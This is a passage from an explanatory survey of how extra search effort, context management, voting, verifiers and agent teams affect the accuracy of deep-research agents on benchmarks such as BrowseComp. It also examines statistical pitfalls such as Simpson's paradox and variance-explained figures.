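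Removing parts of the system shows where the 12 points came from. When BATS stopped at its first verified answer, it scored 18.7%. Without planning it scored 17.0%, without checking 15.4%, and without either 14.6%, the same as the tracker on its own. The tracker therefore accounts for about 2 points, planning and checking together for about 4, and the new attempts after the first verified answer for about 6, or half the gain. BATS is something between one long run and several short ones, since each attempt starts fresh but can read summaries of the earlier ones.

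The version of BATS that stops at its first verified answer is closer to a single run, and it also gained more from larger budgets than the plain agent did. On BrowseComp-ZH with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plain agent never scored above 30.7%, however many calls it was allowed. BATS rose from 29.8% with three calls per tool to 37.4% with 200. It scored 39.1% in a separate test with 100 calls per tool, but the benchmark's 289 questions are too few to tell whether the second hundred calls helped.

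Liu and colleagues also compared BATS with running the plain agent several times independently and taking the most common answer. BATS was more accurate at every budget on 200 BrowseComp questions. On BrowseComp-ZH, it reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while the independent runs needed more than 50 cents to match that.

### Making room for a longer run

An agent that keeps searching eventually fills its context window, the most text a model can hold at once. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) allowed its agent up to 200 tool calls with a context window of 128,000 tokens. If the agent uses all 200, it has an average of 640 tokens per call, including the model's own reasoning, but one long web page can take up as many as 95,000.

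Context management frees up room by removing or condensing earlier material. Chang and colleagues compared 12 methods, including cutting off the oldest text, summarising the conversation and clearing selected parts of it. The best was a scratchpad:

1. The agent carries out a round of research, and the raw results enter its context.
2. It writes its main findings, its current hypotheses and the questions still open into a set of notes stored outside the conversation.
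3. Earlier steps drop out of the context, leaving the current step.
4. The agent plans the next round with the help of its notes, and updates them when the round is over.

In the video game question, the notes might list the four candidate series, record which two have failed and why, and add that the photographer's publication is still unchecked. The agent no longer has the web pages behind those findings. It may have kept only what seemed important when it wrote the notes, so if another detail becomes relevant 50 searches later, it has to find that detail again. A mistaken interpretation can also stay in the notes after the evidence for it is gone.

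Without the scratchpad, the same trained Rufus-Air model scored 10.7 points lower on BrowseComp. By comparison, the training stage devoted to searching had added 3.0 points. The scratchpad made no difference on the other two search benchmarks because no run was long enough to need it.

Summarising made little difference in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They tested SLIM, a system that summarises the run every 50 steps. On BrowseComp, it scored 0.8 points above the plain agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.9 above with Flash and 1.2 below with Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because an agent that makes 14 searches seldom reaches the first summary.

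BATS makes far longer runs, but it already replaces them with summaries at every new attempt. Deleting old tool results as well barely changed accuracy (24.6% against 24.3%), but it saved money by cutting the tokens re-read from earlier steps by more than half.

#### Emptying the context and starting again

A cruder method is to delete everything when the context fills up and restart from the original question. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 used it for their BrowseComp scores. After a restart, the agent has no record of what it has searched for or ruled out, so its next attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Chang and colleagues describe this as turning the token budget into repeated independent attempts, and chose not to use it because they wanted to measure a single run.

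Restarting differs from Pass@K in one respect. The agent only gets another attempt if it filled its context without answering, and a wrong answer ends the process. Suppose each attempt ends in a right answer with probability $c$, a wrong answer with probability $w$, and a full context with probability $u$, where the three add up to 1. With up to $K$ attempts, the chance of ending on a right answer is

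$$c + uc + u^2c + \dots + u^{K-1}c = c\,\frac{1-u^K}{1-u}$$

which approaches $c/(c+w)$ as $K$ grows. About 10% of Rufus-Air's BrowseComp runs exhausted their tokens or overflowed the context, and practically none of these were correct. With $c = 0.37$ and $u = 0.10$, unlimited restarts would raise accuracy to 41% at most, because most of its failures are wrong answers. Tongyi DeepResearch has much more to gain. In Liu and Zhu's tests on BrowseComp-Plus it was right on 52% of questions and ended without an answer on 38%, so the same formula gives 84%.

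Those figures are too optimistic because the formula gives every question the same chance of filling the context. Questions that fill it once are probably harder than average and likely to fill it again. Still, the formula shows why a score with restarts isn't comparable with a score from one run, even if both come from the same model with the same context window.

#### Long runs that fail

Rufus-Air answered 88% of questions correctly when it finished within 25 rounds of tool calls, 64% when it took between 25 and 50, and under 30% when it took longer. It averaged 92 rounds on the questions it got wrong and 43 on those it got right. Chang and colleagues conclude that searching beyond about 50 rounds is a sign that the agent is stuck.

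Running past 50 rounds does predict failure, but that doesn't mean the agent should stop there, since the hardest questions also take the longest. At least two runs in five must go past 50 rounds, because overall accuracy is only 37% even though the shorter runs do so well. Some of these long runs end in a right answer, which would be lost if the agent always stopped at 50.

### More searches, shorter results

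The text a search returns also affects how many searches an agent can make. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B, both 2026 models. It compared three harnesses, all searching the same index of passages. A harness is the program that carries out an agent's tool calls and determines what text the agent receives. The table below shows results for the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and its fourth column multiplies searches by tokens per search.

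| Agent and harness | Searches | Tokens per search | Search text per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Tongyi DeepResearch | 4.5 | 26,316 | 118,000 | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenResearcher | 12.1 | 3,690 | 45,000 | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4, CORE | 16.8 | 3,365 | 57,000 | 94.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.7 | 20,757 | 77,000 | 77.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, OpenResearcher | 6.0 | 3,022 | 18,000 | 80.7% |
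| Qwen3.8-27B, CORE | 5.1 | 3,701 | 19,000 | 87.1% |

For GPT-5.4, accuracy rises with the number of searches. But the agent that searched nearly four times as often took in about half as much search text, so it put in more effort by number of calls but less by number of tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B, the best result came with fewer searches than the second best. The experiment varied the harness and let the agent decide how many searches to run, so the table can't show how much an extra search changes accuracy.

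GPT-5.4 with CORE searched more than twice as much on BrowseComp-Wikipedia as on BrowseComp-Plus but did far worse, because the questions and the collection were harder. On BrowseComp-Wikipedia, where the agent has to search six million articles, it made 41.7 searches per question and got 51.3% right.

CORE keeps its results short by searching over passages of about a thousand tokens and returning only the most relevant extract from each. It also replaces extracts the agent has already seen with a short reference. When an extract isn't enough, the agent can go back to the source and read the text around it. One BrowseComp-Plus question asks for the room that a best-selling author credited in the introduction to her book. A search returned a quotation that broke off just before the room's name, so the agent reopened the document and read the rest of the sentence.

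Vuong and colleagues group these last two features as context management. Adding them raised Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 70.8% to 80.1%. Much of this 9.3-point gain may come from being able to read more of a source, because the version without these features could not open documents at all. Rufus-Air's scratchpad produced a similar gain of 10.7 points, but it works by removing text.

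### When there is no answer to find

Every BrowseComp question has an answer, so continuing to search is never wrong in principle, but people also ask questions that have none. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows yet, such as the winner of the 2030 football World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. For each kind, the team chose answerable questions of similar length and subject, so that an agent couldn't tell the two apart by their wording.

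An agent gets an answerable question right by answering it correctly, and an unanswerable one right by declining to give a definite answer, for instance by asking what the user means. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders 84% of the time.

Over-searching means making searches that do not improve the answer. It is hard to observe in a single run because an agent may go from a right answer to a wrong one and back again. Xie and colleagues therefore define it over a set of questions. An agent over-searches when further searches bring a diminishing or vanishing improvement in the share of questions it gets right while the cost continues to rise. Including diminishing improvement makes the definition very broad, because a mix of easy and hard questions is enough to make improvement diminish even when every search is worth making. The stricter reading, in which the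 improvement has practically vanished, is more useful.

To track the cost, the group divides the total cost of all questions by the number the agent gets right. The cost of a question $q$ is

$$\text{Cost}(q) = g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,|S_q|$$

where $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads, and $|S_q|$ the number of searches. One search therefore counts as much as writing 500 tokens.

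The main experiment raised the search limit for o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, from 0 to 19. On answerable questions, accuracy jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. On unanswerable ones, the share of correct refusals fell steadily as the limit rose. The cost per correct response went up throughout.

Without searching, o4-mini answered 62.5% of the answerable questions correctly and declined 52.3% of the unanswerable ones. With up to ten searches, it answered 73.2% correctly and declined 49.2%. The questions were split evenly between the two types, so the gain of more than ten points clearly outweighed the loss of three. The tradeoff would be worse for a user whose questions were mostly unanswerable.

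The limit of ten can't have stopped the agent very often. Its cost per correct response was about 1,020, and it answered about 61% of all questions correctly, so its cost per question was around 620. At 500 per search, it could have averaged at most slightly more than one search per question. These questions are much easier than BrowseComp's, so a peak near seven searches is weak evidence about where a deep-research agent should stop.

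The same trade-off appears on average across all nine models. With search, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct refusals fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall is due to one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct refusals dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight, correct refusals fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, refused slightly more often when it could search.

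A likely reason for the fall is that searches return text that looks like an answer. Xie and colleagues sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none, for example by pointing out a contradiction. Agents declined to answer 89–99% of the time, depending on the model, when they saw only documents suggesting there was no answer, but 16–20% of the time when they saw only documents that seemed to support one. The documents may not explain the whole gap, since questions that turn up explicit doubt may be easier to recognise as unanswerable anyway. Documents suggesting there was no answer made up only 13–22% of what the agents retrieved for unanswerable questions. People write far more about what is known than about what isn't, so an agent that keeps searching will mostly find text that seems to support an answer.

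Poor search results made the agents spend more without improving their accuracy. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages raised the cost per correct response 3.6-fold on average across six models, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 70.1%.

OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, the only deep-research system in the study, had the highest accuracy on answerable questions in its model family and the lowest rate of correct refusals. Each of its correct responses cost 221 times as much as one from GPT-4o-mini without search.

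A sentence or two of instruction changed how often models declined to answer more than search did. Six of the models declined 52.5% of unanswerable questions without search and 50.2% with it. When their instructions said that declining was acceptable, they declined 60.2%. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points, and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter.

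## What several runs with combined answers add

Several independent runs are more likely to find the answer than one, because mistakes in one run don't carry over to the next. But their answers usually differ, so the system needs a way to choose among them.

### Choosing one answer

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which picks the answer that the most runs gave. The other common rules need a score for each run's answer. A verifier, a model that checks a proposed answer against the question's conditions, can supply it. Best-of-K picks the answer with the highest single score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the runs that gave the same answer and picks the largest total:

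$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i=a} s_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer from run $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. A plain vote is the same formula with every score set to 1.

In the earlier invented example of eight runs on the video game question, the verifier checks each run's answer separately and scores it by the share of the question's five conditions that it can confirm.

| Answer | Runs | Scores | Total |
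|---|---|---|---|
| Game A (right) | 2 | 1.0, 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Game B | 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Games C, D and E | 1 each | 0.2 each | 0.2 each |

The vote picks game B. Best-of-8 and weighted voting both pick game A, even though the verifier missed one condition in one of its two checks.

The two scoring rules can also pick different answers. If game B met four of the five conditions, its total would be 2.4 and weighted voting would pick it, while best-of-8 would still pick A. A single verifier error is more likely to change the best-of-8 result. If the verifier gave A 0.8 both times and mistakenly gave C full marks, best-of-8 would pick C, while weighted voting would still pick A.

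### Right answers that lose the vote

Zeng and colleagues ran their agents up to 32 times on each of their 100 BrowseComp questions. With a limit of 50 calls per run, GLM-4.5 answered 16% of questions correctly with one run and 67% in at least one of 32 runs. Majority voting reached 35.7% with eight runs and only 40.8% with 32. So on about 26 questions, at least one of the 32 runs found the right answer but the vote selected a wrong one. In terms of the two-step account, the extra runs helped much more with finding the answer than with choosing it.

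Some of the 67% may be luck, because Pass@K gives full credit for a question if even one run guesses the answer. If each run had an independent 2% chance of guessing correctly on each question, 32 runs would produce at least one correct guess on nearly half the questions. The real effect should be much smaller, since correct guesses probably cluster on a few easy-to-guess questions.

If GLM-4.5 had an independent 16% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, 32 runs would together find the answers to 99.6% of the questions. Instead, all 32 runs failed on a third of them, which fits a benchmark that mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

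Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. Suppose each run gives the right answer with probability $p$ and the most popular wrong answer with probability $w$. With enough runs, the vote is almost always right if $p > w$ and almost always wrong if $p < w$. If an agent is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, voting over many runs raises its accuracy to nearly 100%. If it instead gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, its accuracy falls from 30% toward zero as runs are added.

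Voting can therefore do worse than a single run. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote over eight runs on BrowseComp with three search agents. Voting raised the accuracy of the paper's own agent from 55.0% to 56.2%, but lowered that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max from 64.0% to 60.0% and that of Seed-2.0-Pro from 70.2% to 67.0%.

### What it costs to check an answer

Zeng and colleagues built their verifier by giving the search agent different instructions. It lists every condition in the question, searches for evidence that the proposed answer meets each one, and reports the share it has confirmed as a score. A condition that the answer contradicts lowers this score by the same amount as one for which the verifier found no evidence. That is a weakness on BrowseComp, where a single contradiction rules out an answer.

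Checking an answer should take less effort than finding one because the verifier already has a name to put in its queries. The table gives the average number of tool calls for finding an answer and then for checking one.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 | 48.3 / 9.0 | 17.4 / 10.6 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

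On BrowseComp, GLM-4.5 needed about four times as many calls to find an answer as to check one. On GAIA, which needs much less searching, K2 saved almost nothing.

These differences made the verifier a much better use of extra calls than more runs. Going from eight runs to 32 took GLM-4.5 about 560 more calls per question and raised the vote's accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%. Checking the answers from the original eight runs took only about 100 calls and raised accuracy to 45% with weighted voting. More runs therefore used roughly 110 calls per percentage point gained, and checking used 11. K2 showed the same pattern. About 370 more search calls raised its accuracy from around 10% to 15.2%, while 77 verifier calls raised it from the same starting point to 18%. With 100 questions, the exact gains are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain such a clear advantage for the verifier on both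 models.

The call counts don't quite match. The 24 extra runs used 560 calls, or about 23 per run, far below the 75.3 in the table. The 75.3 can't come from the same set-up, because the extra runs were limited to 50 calls each. It may include budget forcing. If each extra run had used 75.3 calls, the 24 would have needed about 1,800, and the verifier's advantage would have been even larger.

More verifier effort also improved accuracy, though less predictably. K2's best-of-8 accuracy reached 20% when the program prompted the verifier to keep checking. GLM-4.5's best-of-8 accuracy peaked at 42%, when the verifier checked each answer several times and the scores were averaged. That is no better than the 45% from weighted voting with less checking, so the rule for combining scores may matter as much as the effort put into producing them.

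#### Questions where checking doesn't help

On xbench-DeepSearch, a single GLM-4.5 run scored 58% and a vote over eight runs scored 67.6%. Adding the verifier raised the score only to 68.0%. One of the benchmark's questions asks for the maximum context length of OpenAI's codex-1 as of a certain date. The proposed answer, 192,000 tokens, gives the verifier no useful place to start, so it has to find the same page the search agent needed and answer the question again.

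Liu and colleagues suggest a similar reason for a small effect in their tests. Removing the checking step from their budget-aware system lowered the score by 3.3 points on BrowseComp but by only one point on HLE-Search, whose questions are shorter and contain fewer details to check. One point on HLE-Search is two questions, so the step may have had no effect there.

### The combined systems

Zeng and colleagues then combined everything into what they call "Heavy" versions of the models. For GLM-4.5 on BrowseComp, the system works as follows:

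1. The agent answers the question in 32 independent runs, each with one round of budget forcing.
2. The verifier checks each run's answer four times, and the system averages the four scores.
3. The answer with the highest average becomes the final answer.

This scored 54%, compared with 19% for the plain agent and 27% for one run with budget forcing. At the averages in the table, the 32 runs would take about 2,400 calls and the 128 checks about 2,300. Checking therefore probably takes about as many calls as searching in the final system, although the paper describes the verifier's share of the effort as modest, which is true of the eight-run experiment.

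The accuracy of Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for long searches, rose from 43% to 69% with 16 runs and weighted voting. Tongyi was a poor verifier, so GLM-4.5 checked the answers. GLM-4.5 answers far fewer of these questions by itself but could still help pick out Tongyi's right answers, as one would expect if checking is easier than answering. Because the result depends on both models, it doesn't show how well Tongyi could choose among its own answers.

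The gains were smaller on GAIA, at 8.0 points for GLM-4.5 and 2.2 for Tongyi. Both models started from higher scores there, and checking saved fewer calls.

### Scores from the runs themselves

A separate verifier may be less necessary with newer models. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran three open models eight times on each of 150 BrowseComp questions. They used the confidence each run reported in its own answer instead of a verifier. They also tried a rule that takes the answer from the run with the fewest tool calls, and an "aggregator", an agent that can search the text of all eight runs before it writes the final answer.

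| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 27.4% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Majority vote | 32.7% | 47.3% | 60.7% |
| Fewest tool calls | 41.3% | 56.0% | 67.3% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 50.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Highest confidence | 51.3% | 58.7% | 70.7% |
| Aggregator | 56.0% | 62.7% | 71.3% |

At least one of GLM-4.7-Flash's eight runs was right on 59% of questions. The vote selected a correct answer on a little over half of those questions, and the highest-confidence rule did so on about 87%, with no extra calls. The model's confidence scores evidently contain some information about which runs went well, which a plain vote doesn't use.

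The fewest-calls rule beat the vote for all three models. This fits the earlier finding that very long runs are usually stuck. Among runs on the same question, shorter ones are more likely to be right, even though adding more runs raises accuracy.

Self-reported confidence was less useful on DeepSearchQA, where a question can have several answers and the agent has to find them all. Picking GLM-4.7-Flash's most confident run raised accuracy only from 32.4% to 35.3%. Lee and colleagues found that the models judged their own answers poorly on that benchmark.

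The aggregator had the highest score in every column, but with 150 questions its lead over the confidence rules is uncertain. A much simpler method, giving a model the eight final answers and asking it to write a single answer, came within three points of the aggregator on BrowseComp for every model. The aggregator had a clearer advantage on long reports, where different runs contribute different useful parts. Averaged over six benchmarks, the aggregator added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

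An aggregator can also be more accurate than any rule for picking one of the runs could be. When the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 aggregated GLM-4.7-Flash's runs, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus exceeded Pass@8, the share of questions that at least one of the eight runs answered correctly. The aggregator must therefore have correctly answered a few questions that all eight runs got wrong, presumably because different runs had found different parts of the evidence.

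### Teams that divide the work

A team of agents can avoid some of the duplicated searching in independent runs by having one agent assign different parts of the question to the others. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a coordinating model sends out several searchers with differently worded queries and sorts their findings into a graph that links each claim to the evidence for and against it. The model then checks the graph for unsupported claims, contradictions and parts of the question that no searcher has covered, and sends out new searchers to address them. Once it rates the graph as good enough or runs out of budget, it answers using only the question and the graph.

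With eight initial searchers, the team scored 74.5% on BrowseComp, 18 points more than a vote over eight independent runs of the same searcher. With 64, it scored 86.2%. The 64-searcher team's searchers used 25.6 million tokens per question, compared with 0.4 million for one plain run, and accuracy rose by an average of about five points with each doubling of tokens.

The comparison with voting doesn't hold computation equal, because the coordinator starts with eight searchers and sends out more as it goes. The coordinator was also trained for this job, which a vote doesn't need. One of the paper's tests holds the searching fixed. When the coordinator received the searchers' findings as plain text instead of a graph, the team scored 69.3%. The graph therefore accounts for about five of the 18 points, and the rest probably comes from the follow-up searches and the coordinator's training.

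Few results compare teams of search agents with single agents at equal total effort, and the closest ones are much less favourable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and the same maximum number of steps in total. On BrowseComp-Plus, single agents averaged 31.8%. Teams whose members debated with one another averaged 34.7%, and teams under a lead agent did about as well as single agents. Teams whose members worked separately averaged about 21%, which is 35% lower than single agents in relative terms. In those teams, the program joined the members' outputs without a vote or check, and each member was allowed fewer steps than the single agent.

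Even in this comparison, the teams used more effort in practice. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues' single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while the teams under a lead agent took 27.7. It also found no sign that a token limit was enforced on each attempt. The single agents stopped early, as agents with generous call limits often do. The led teams took nearly four times as many turns for practically the same accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus.

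*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, reports a result in the same direction. On 200 BrowseComp questions, a team of agents scored 68.5% with 721 steps, compared with 66.0% for a single agent that cleared its context and restarted whenever the context filled up. The difference is five questions, and the team took more steps than any other method in the comparison.

*CHART* (2026) provides a fairer test of parallel searching by studying it within a single agent. It trained two agents from the same base model, each with a budget of about 25 searches. One made a single search per turn, and the other made about four at once. The parallel agent was 4.0 points more accurate. The other agent made 3.5 times as many model calls because it had to reread its growing context before every search. With only one pair of training runs, the accuracy gain could be partly chance, but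 the reduction in model calls follows directly from how the agents work. The results suggest that one agent can get some of the benefit people attribute to teams by sending its queries in batches.

### Anthropic's variance figure

Anthropic's explanation for why teams do well is that they use more tokens. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and several subagents that search in parallel. On an internal set of research tasks, a team of Claude models outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. A team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, and the post does not indicate that the 90.2% comparison corrected for this.

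The post's best-known figure concerns BrowseComp. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. "Explained" has a narrow statistical meaning here. The usual measure compares the errors from predicting each score $y_i$ using token use with the errors from predicting the average score $\bar y$ every time:

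$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction. A value of 80% means that token use removes four fifths of the squared error. It doesn't mean that tokens produce 80% of the right answers, or that giving an agent more tokens would raise its score.

The figure also depends on which systems are compared. Suppose accuracy rises by five points with each doubling of tokens, and other factors add variation with a standard deviation of five points. If token use has a standard deviation of two doublings across systems, it explains $10^2/(10^2+5^2) = 80\%$ of the variance in accuracy. If the standard deviation is one doubling, token use explains 50%, even though each doubling still adds five points.

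Anthropic gives no sample size or regression method, and doesn't state whether it compared questions, runs or whole systems. It seems most likely that it compared whole systems, because each single answer is either right or wrong, and explaining 95% of that variance would require predicting nearly every outcome. The relationship can even reverse among single questions, as it did for Rufus-Air.

An association between token use and accuracy could arise because spending more tokens helps, because better systems tend to work longer, or both. The post reports a larger performance gain from upgrading Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 than from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

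Kim and colleagues published the method behind a broader regression that used measures of model ability and team coordination to predict performance in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark. It explained 37% of the variance in data held back from the fitting. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, because predicting results on six benchmarks, including ones for coding and planning, is harder than predicting them on BrowseComp alone. But a regression usually explains more of the variance in the data used to fit it than in new data, and Anthropic doesn't say which data its 80% refers to.

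## What else can produce the same curves

Anthropic's regression probably compared systems that differed in more than their token use, and many plots of accuracy against searching have the same problem. The longer runs may have involved harder questions or a better model. Some right answers may also come from the model's memory, or from a web page that contains the benchmark's answers. Any of these can bend a curve up or down, regardless of what an extra search does.

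### Hard questions make runs longer

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained AgentFounder-30B, an open search model from Alibaba, and counted its tool calls in three runs on each question of four benchmarks. Accuracy generally fell as the number of calls rose. The limit was 128 calls, and runs with more than 40 were right 17.5% of the time.

Part of this fall may come from mixing benchmarks. The model scored about 73% on both GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch but 39.9% on BrowseComp, where runs also tend to be much longer than on GAIA. If the 17.5% pools all four benchmarks, it probably reflects mostly BrowseComp questions. Harder questions can also be concentrated in the longer runs within a single benchmark. Su and colleagues describe the runs with over 40 calls as the more challenging cases.

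This can be misleading when, for example, a benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard questions and the agent tends to search longer on the hard ones.

| Questions | Short runs that are right | Long runs that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 100 hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All 200 | 66 of 100 (66%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |

Long runs are ten points more accurate than short runs on both easy and hard questions. Over the whole benchmark, however, they are 32 points less accurate, because 80 of the 100 long runs were on hard questions. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the length of a run and its chance of success. If the extra searching causes the ten-point gains, making every run long instead of short would raise accuracy from 45% to 55%.

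Comparing runs on the same question removes differences in difficulty, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of searching. Suppose each search on a question has a 0.05 probability of finding the answer, and the agent stops when it finds the answer or gives up after 40 searches. Every run that ends early is then right and every run that gives up is wrong, which makes long runs look useless. But the runs that gave up were just unlucky, and raising the limit to 80 searches would raise accuracy from $1-0.95^{40} = 87\%$ to $1-0.95^{80} = 98\%$.

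The shortest AgentFounder runs have a similar problem. Runs with no tool calls were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for runs with a few, and Su and colleagues take this as a sign that tools help. Tools very likely do help, but this comparison is poor evidence for it, because very few runs made no calls (two right out of three would give 66.7%) and the agent chose which questions to answer without searching.

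### The same benchmark with a fixed and a doubled limit

*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied search effort in both ways, by comparing right and wrong attempts and by changing the limit. The benchmark has 400 questions on Korean subjects. Human annotators wrote 300, and an AI agent wrote the other 100, which the team kept only if two smaller models both failed on them. One human-written question asks for a song that is the fourth track on a 2025 album, has a five-character title and contains the Korean word for "it's okay" seven times.

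The questions are hard. On a sample of 30 human-written questions, people given half an hour per question solved one, and GPT-5.5 solved 15. The table below covers all 300 questions, with one attempt per question and at most 10 searches per attempt.

| Model | Accuracy | Searches when right | Searches when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 7.09 | 9.21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 7.88 | 9.51 |
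| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 8.23 | 9.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 7.47 | 9.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 23.3% | 5.20 | 8.10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.0% | 8.11 | 9.69 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 5.26 | 6.73 |
| K-EXAONE-236B-A23B | 10.3% | 8.35 | 9.45 |
| A.X-4.0 | 5.3% | 2.38 | 1.43 |
| HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Think-32B | 2.3% | 6.71 | 6.84 |

Wrong attempts used more searches than right ones in nine of the ten models. The exception, A.X-4.0, often settled on a plausible search result before checking all the conditions. HyperCLOVAX had a difference of only 0.13 and seven right answers, so it is weak evidence for this pattern.

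The ten-search limit probably hides some of the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's wrong attempts averaged 9.80 searches. Attempts that stopped short of the limit made at most nine, so at least 80% of the wrong attempts must have used all ten. Some of those would presumably have gone on for much longer without the limit.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues point out that none of this shows whether a higher limit would help. They tested that separately by doubling the limit from 10 to 20 for two models, with the same 100 questions (80 human-written and 20 generated), instructions, search engine and grading. Accuracy went from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B-it and from 12% to 16% for K-EXAONE.

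Only the limit experiment tests the effect of effort, because the researchers set how much each agent could search, regardless of the question. In the table, an attempt used more searches because of how it was going.

The results are too noisy to settle much, though. With 100 questions, each point is one question. K-EXAONE's four-point gain is most convincing if the higher limit fixed four answers and spoiled none, but even then, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight ($2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$). If about ten of Gemma's answers changed randomly between the two tests, the difference between its scores would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ points, so a true gain of five points could show up as a loss of one.

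The two models may also be poor choices for the test. Gemma averaged well under ten searches even when it was wrong, so the old limit probably didn't constrain it often. The limit constrained K-EXAONE more, and only K-EXAONE improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have been more informative than either, since it reached its limit most often and was a stronger model.

More browsing may bring only small gains on this benchmark. Lee, Yoon and colleagues read failed attempts and found many where the agent had already retrieved useful evidence but lost track of it. One question required the agent to identify a television drama before looking for a song from its soundtrack. The agent started from the song lyrics instead, settled on a song from the wrong drama, and then searched only for material about that drama, so more searches of that kind would not have helped.

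Changing the search engine while keeping the limit at 10 lowered Gemma's accuracy from 29% to 17% and raised K-EXAONE's from 12% to 15%. At least for Gemma, this effect was larger than that of doubling the limit.

### What each search returns

The retriever comparison on BrowseComp-Plus is a cleaner test of search quality. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 and other models with both BM25 and the meaning-based retriever, Qwen3-Embed-8B. With either one, the agent saw only the first 512 tokens of five documents per search, so each search added about the same amount of text. In the table, the arrows go from the BM25 result to the Qwen3-Embed-8B result.

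| Model | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.2 → 21.7 | 55.9% → 70.1% |
| o3 | 25.9 → 24.0 | 49.3% → 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4 → 8.7 | 14.6% → 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.2 → 10.2 | 15.5% → 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.0 → 9.0 | 14.3% → 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6 → 9.8 | 15.5% → 33.0% |

With the better retriever, all six models became more accurate while searching less. GPT-5 found 79.0% of the documents that human annotators had marked as evidence, up from 61.7%. Its accuracy rose almost in proportion, as the ratio of accuracy to the share of evidence found went from 0.91 to 0.89. For o3, the ratio was 0.87 with both retrievers. In terms of the two-step account, the better retriever seems to have helped these two models find the answer but to have barely changed how well they chose it.

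Plotting GPT-5's accuracy against its number of searches from these two results would give a downward-sloping line, which could be misread as evidence that searching more lowers accuracy. It is easier to make the opposite mistake and attribute a gain to extra searching when it came from something else. If a company improves its search engine and also lets its agent search longer, the score rises along with the number of searches, but the better engine may account for most of the gain.

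### Better models may also search more

The same table shows why comparisons between models are hard to interpret. With Qwen3-Embed-8B, GPT-5 and o3 averaged about 23 searches and 67% accuracy, while the other four models averaged about 9 searches and 35%. A line through the two averages rises by about 25 percentage points with each doubling of searches. Chen and colleagues plot a larger set of agents this way and conclude that the agents mostly gain accuracy by running more searches.

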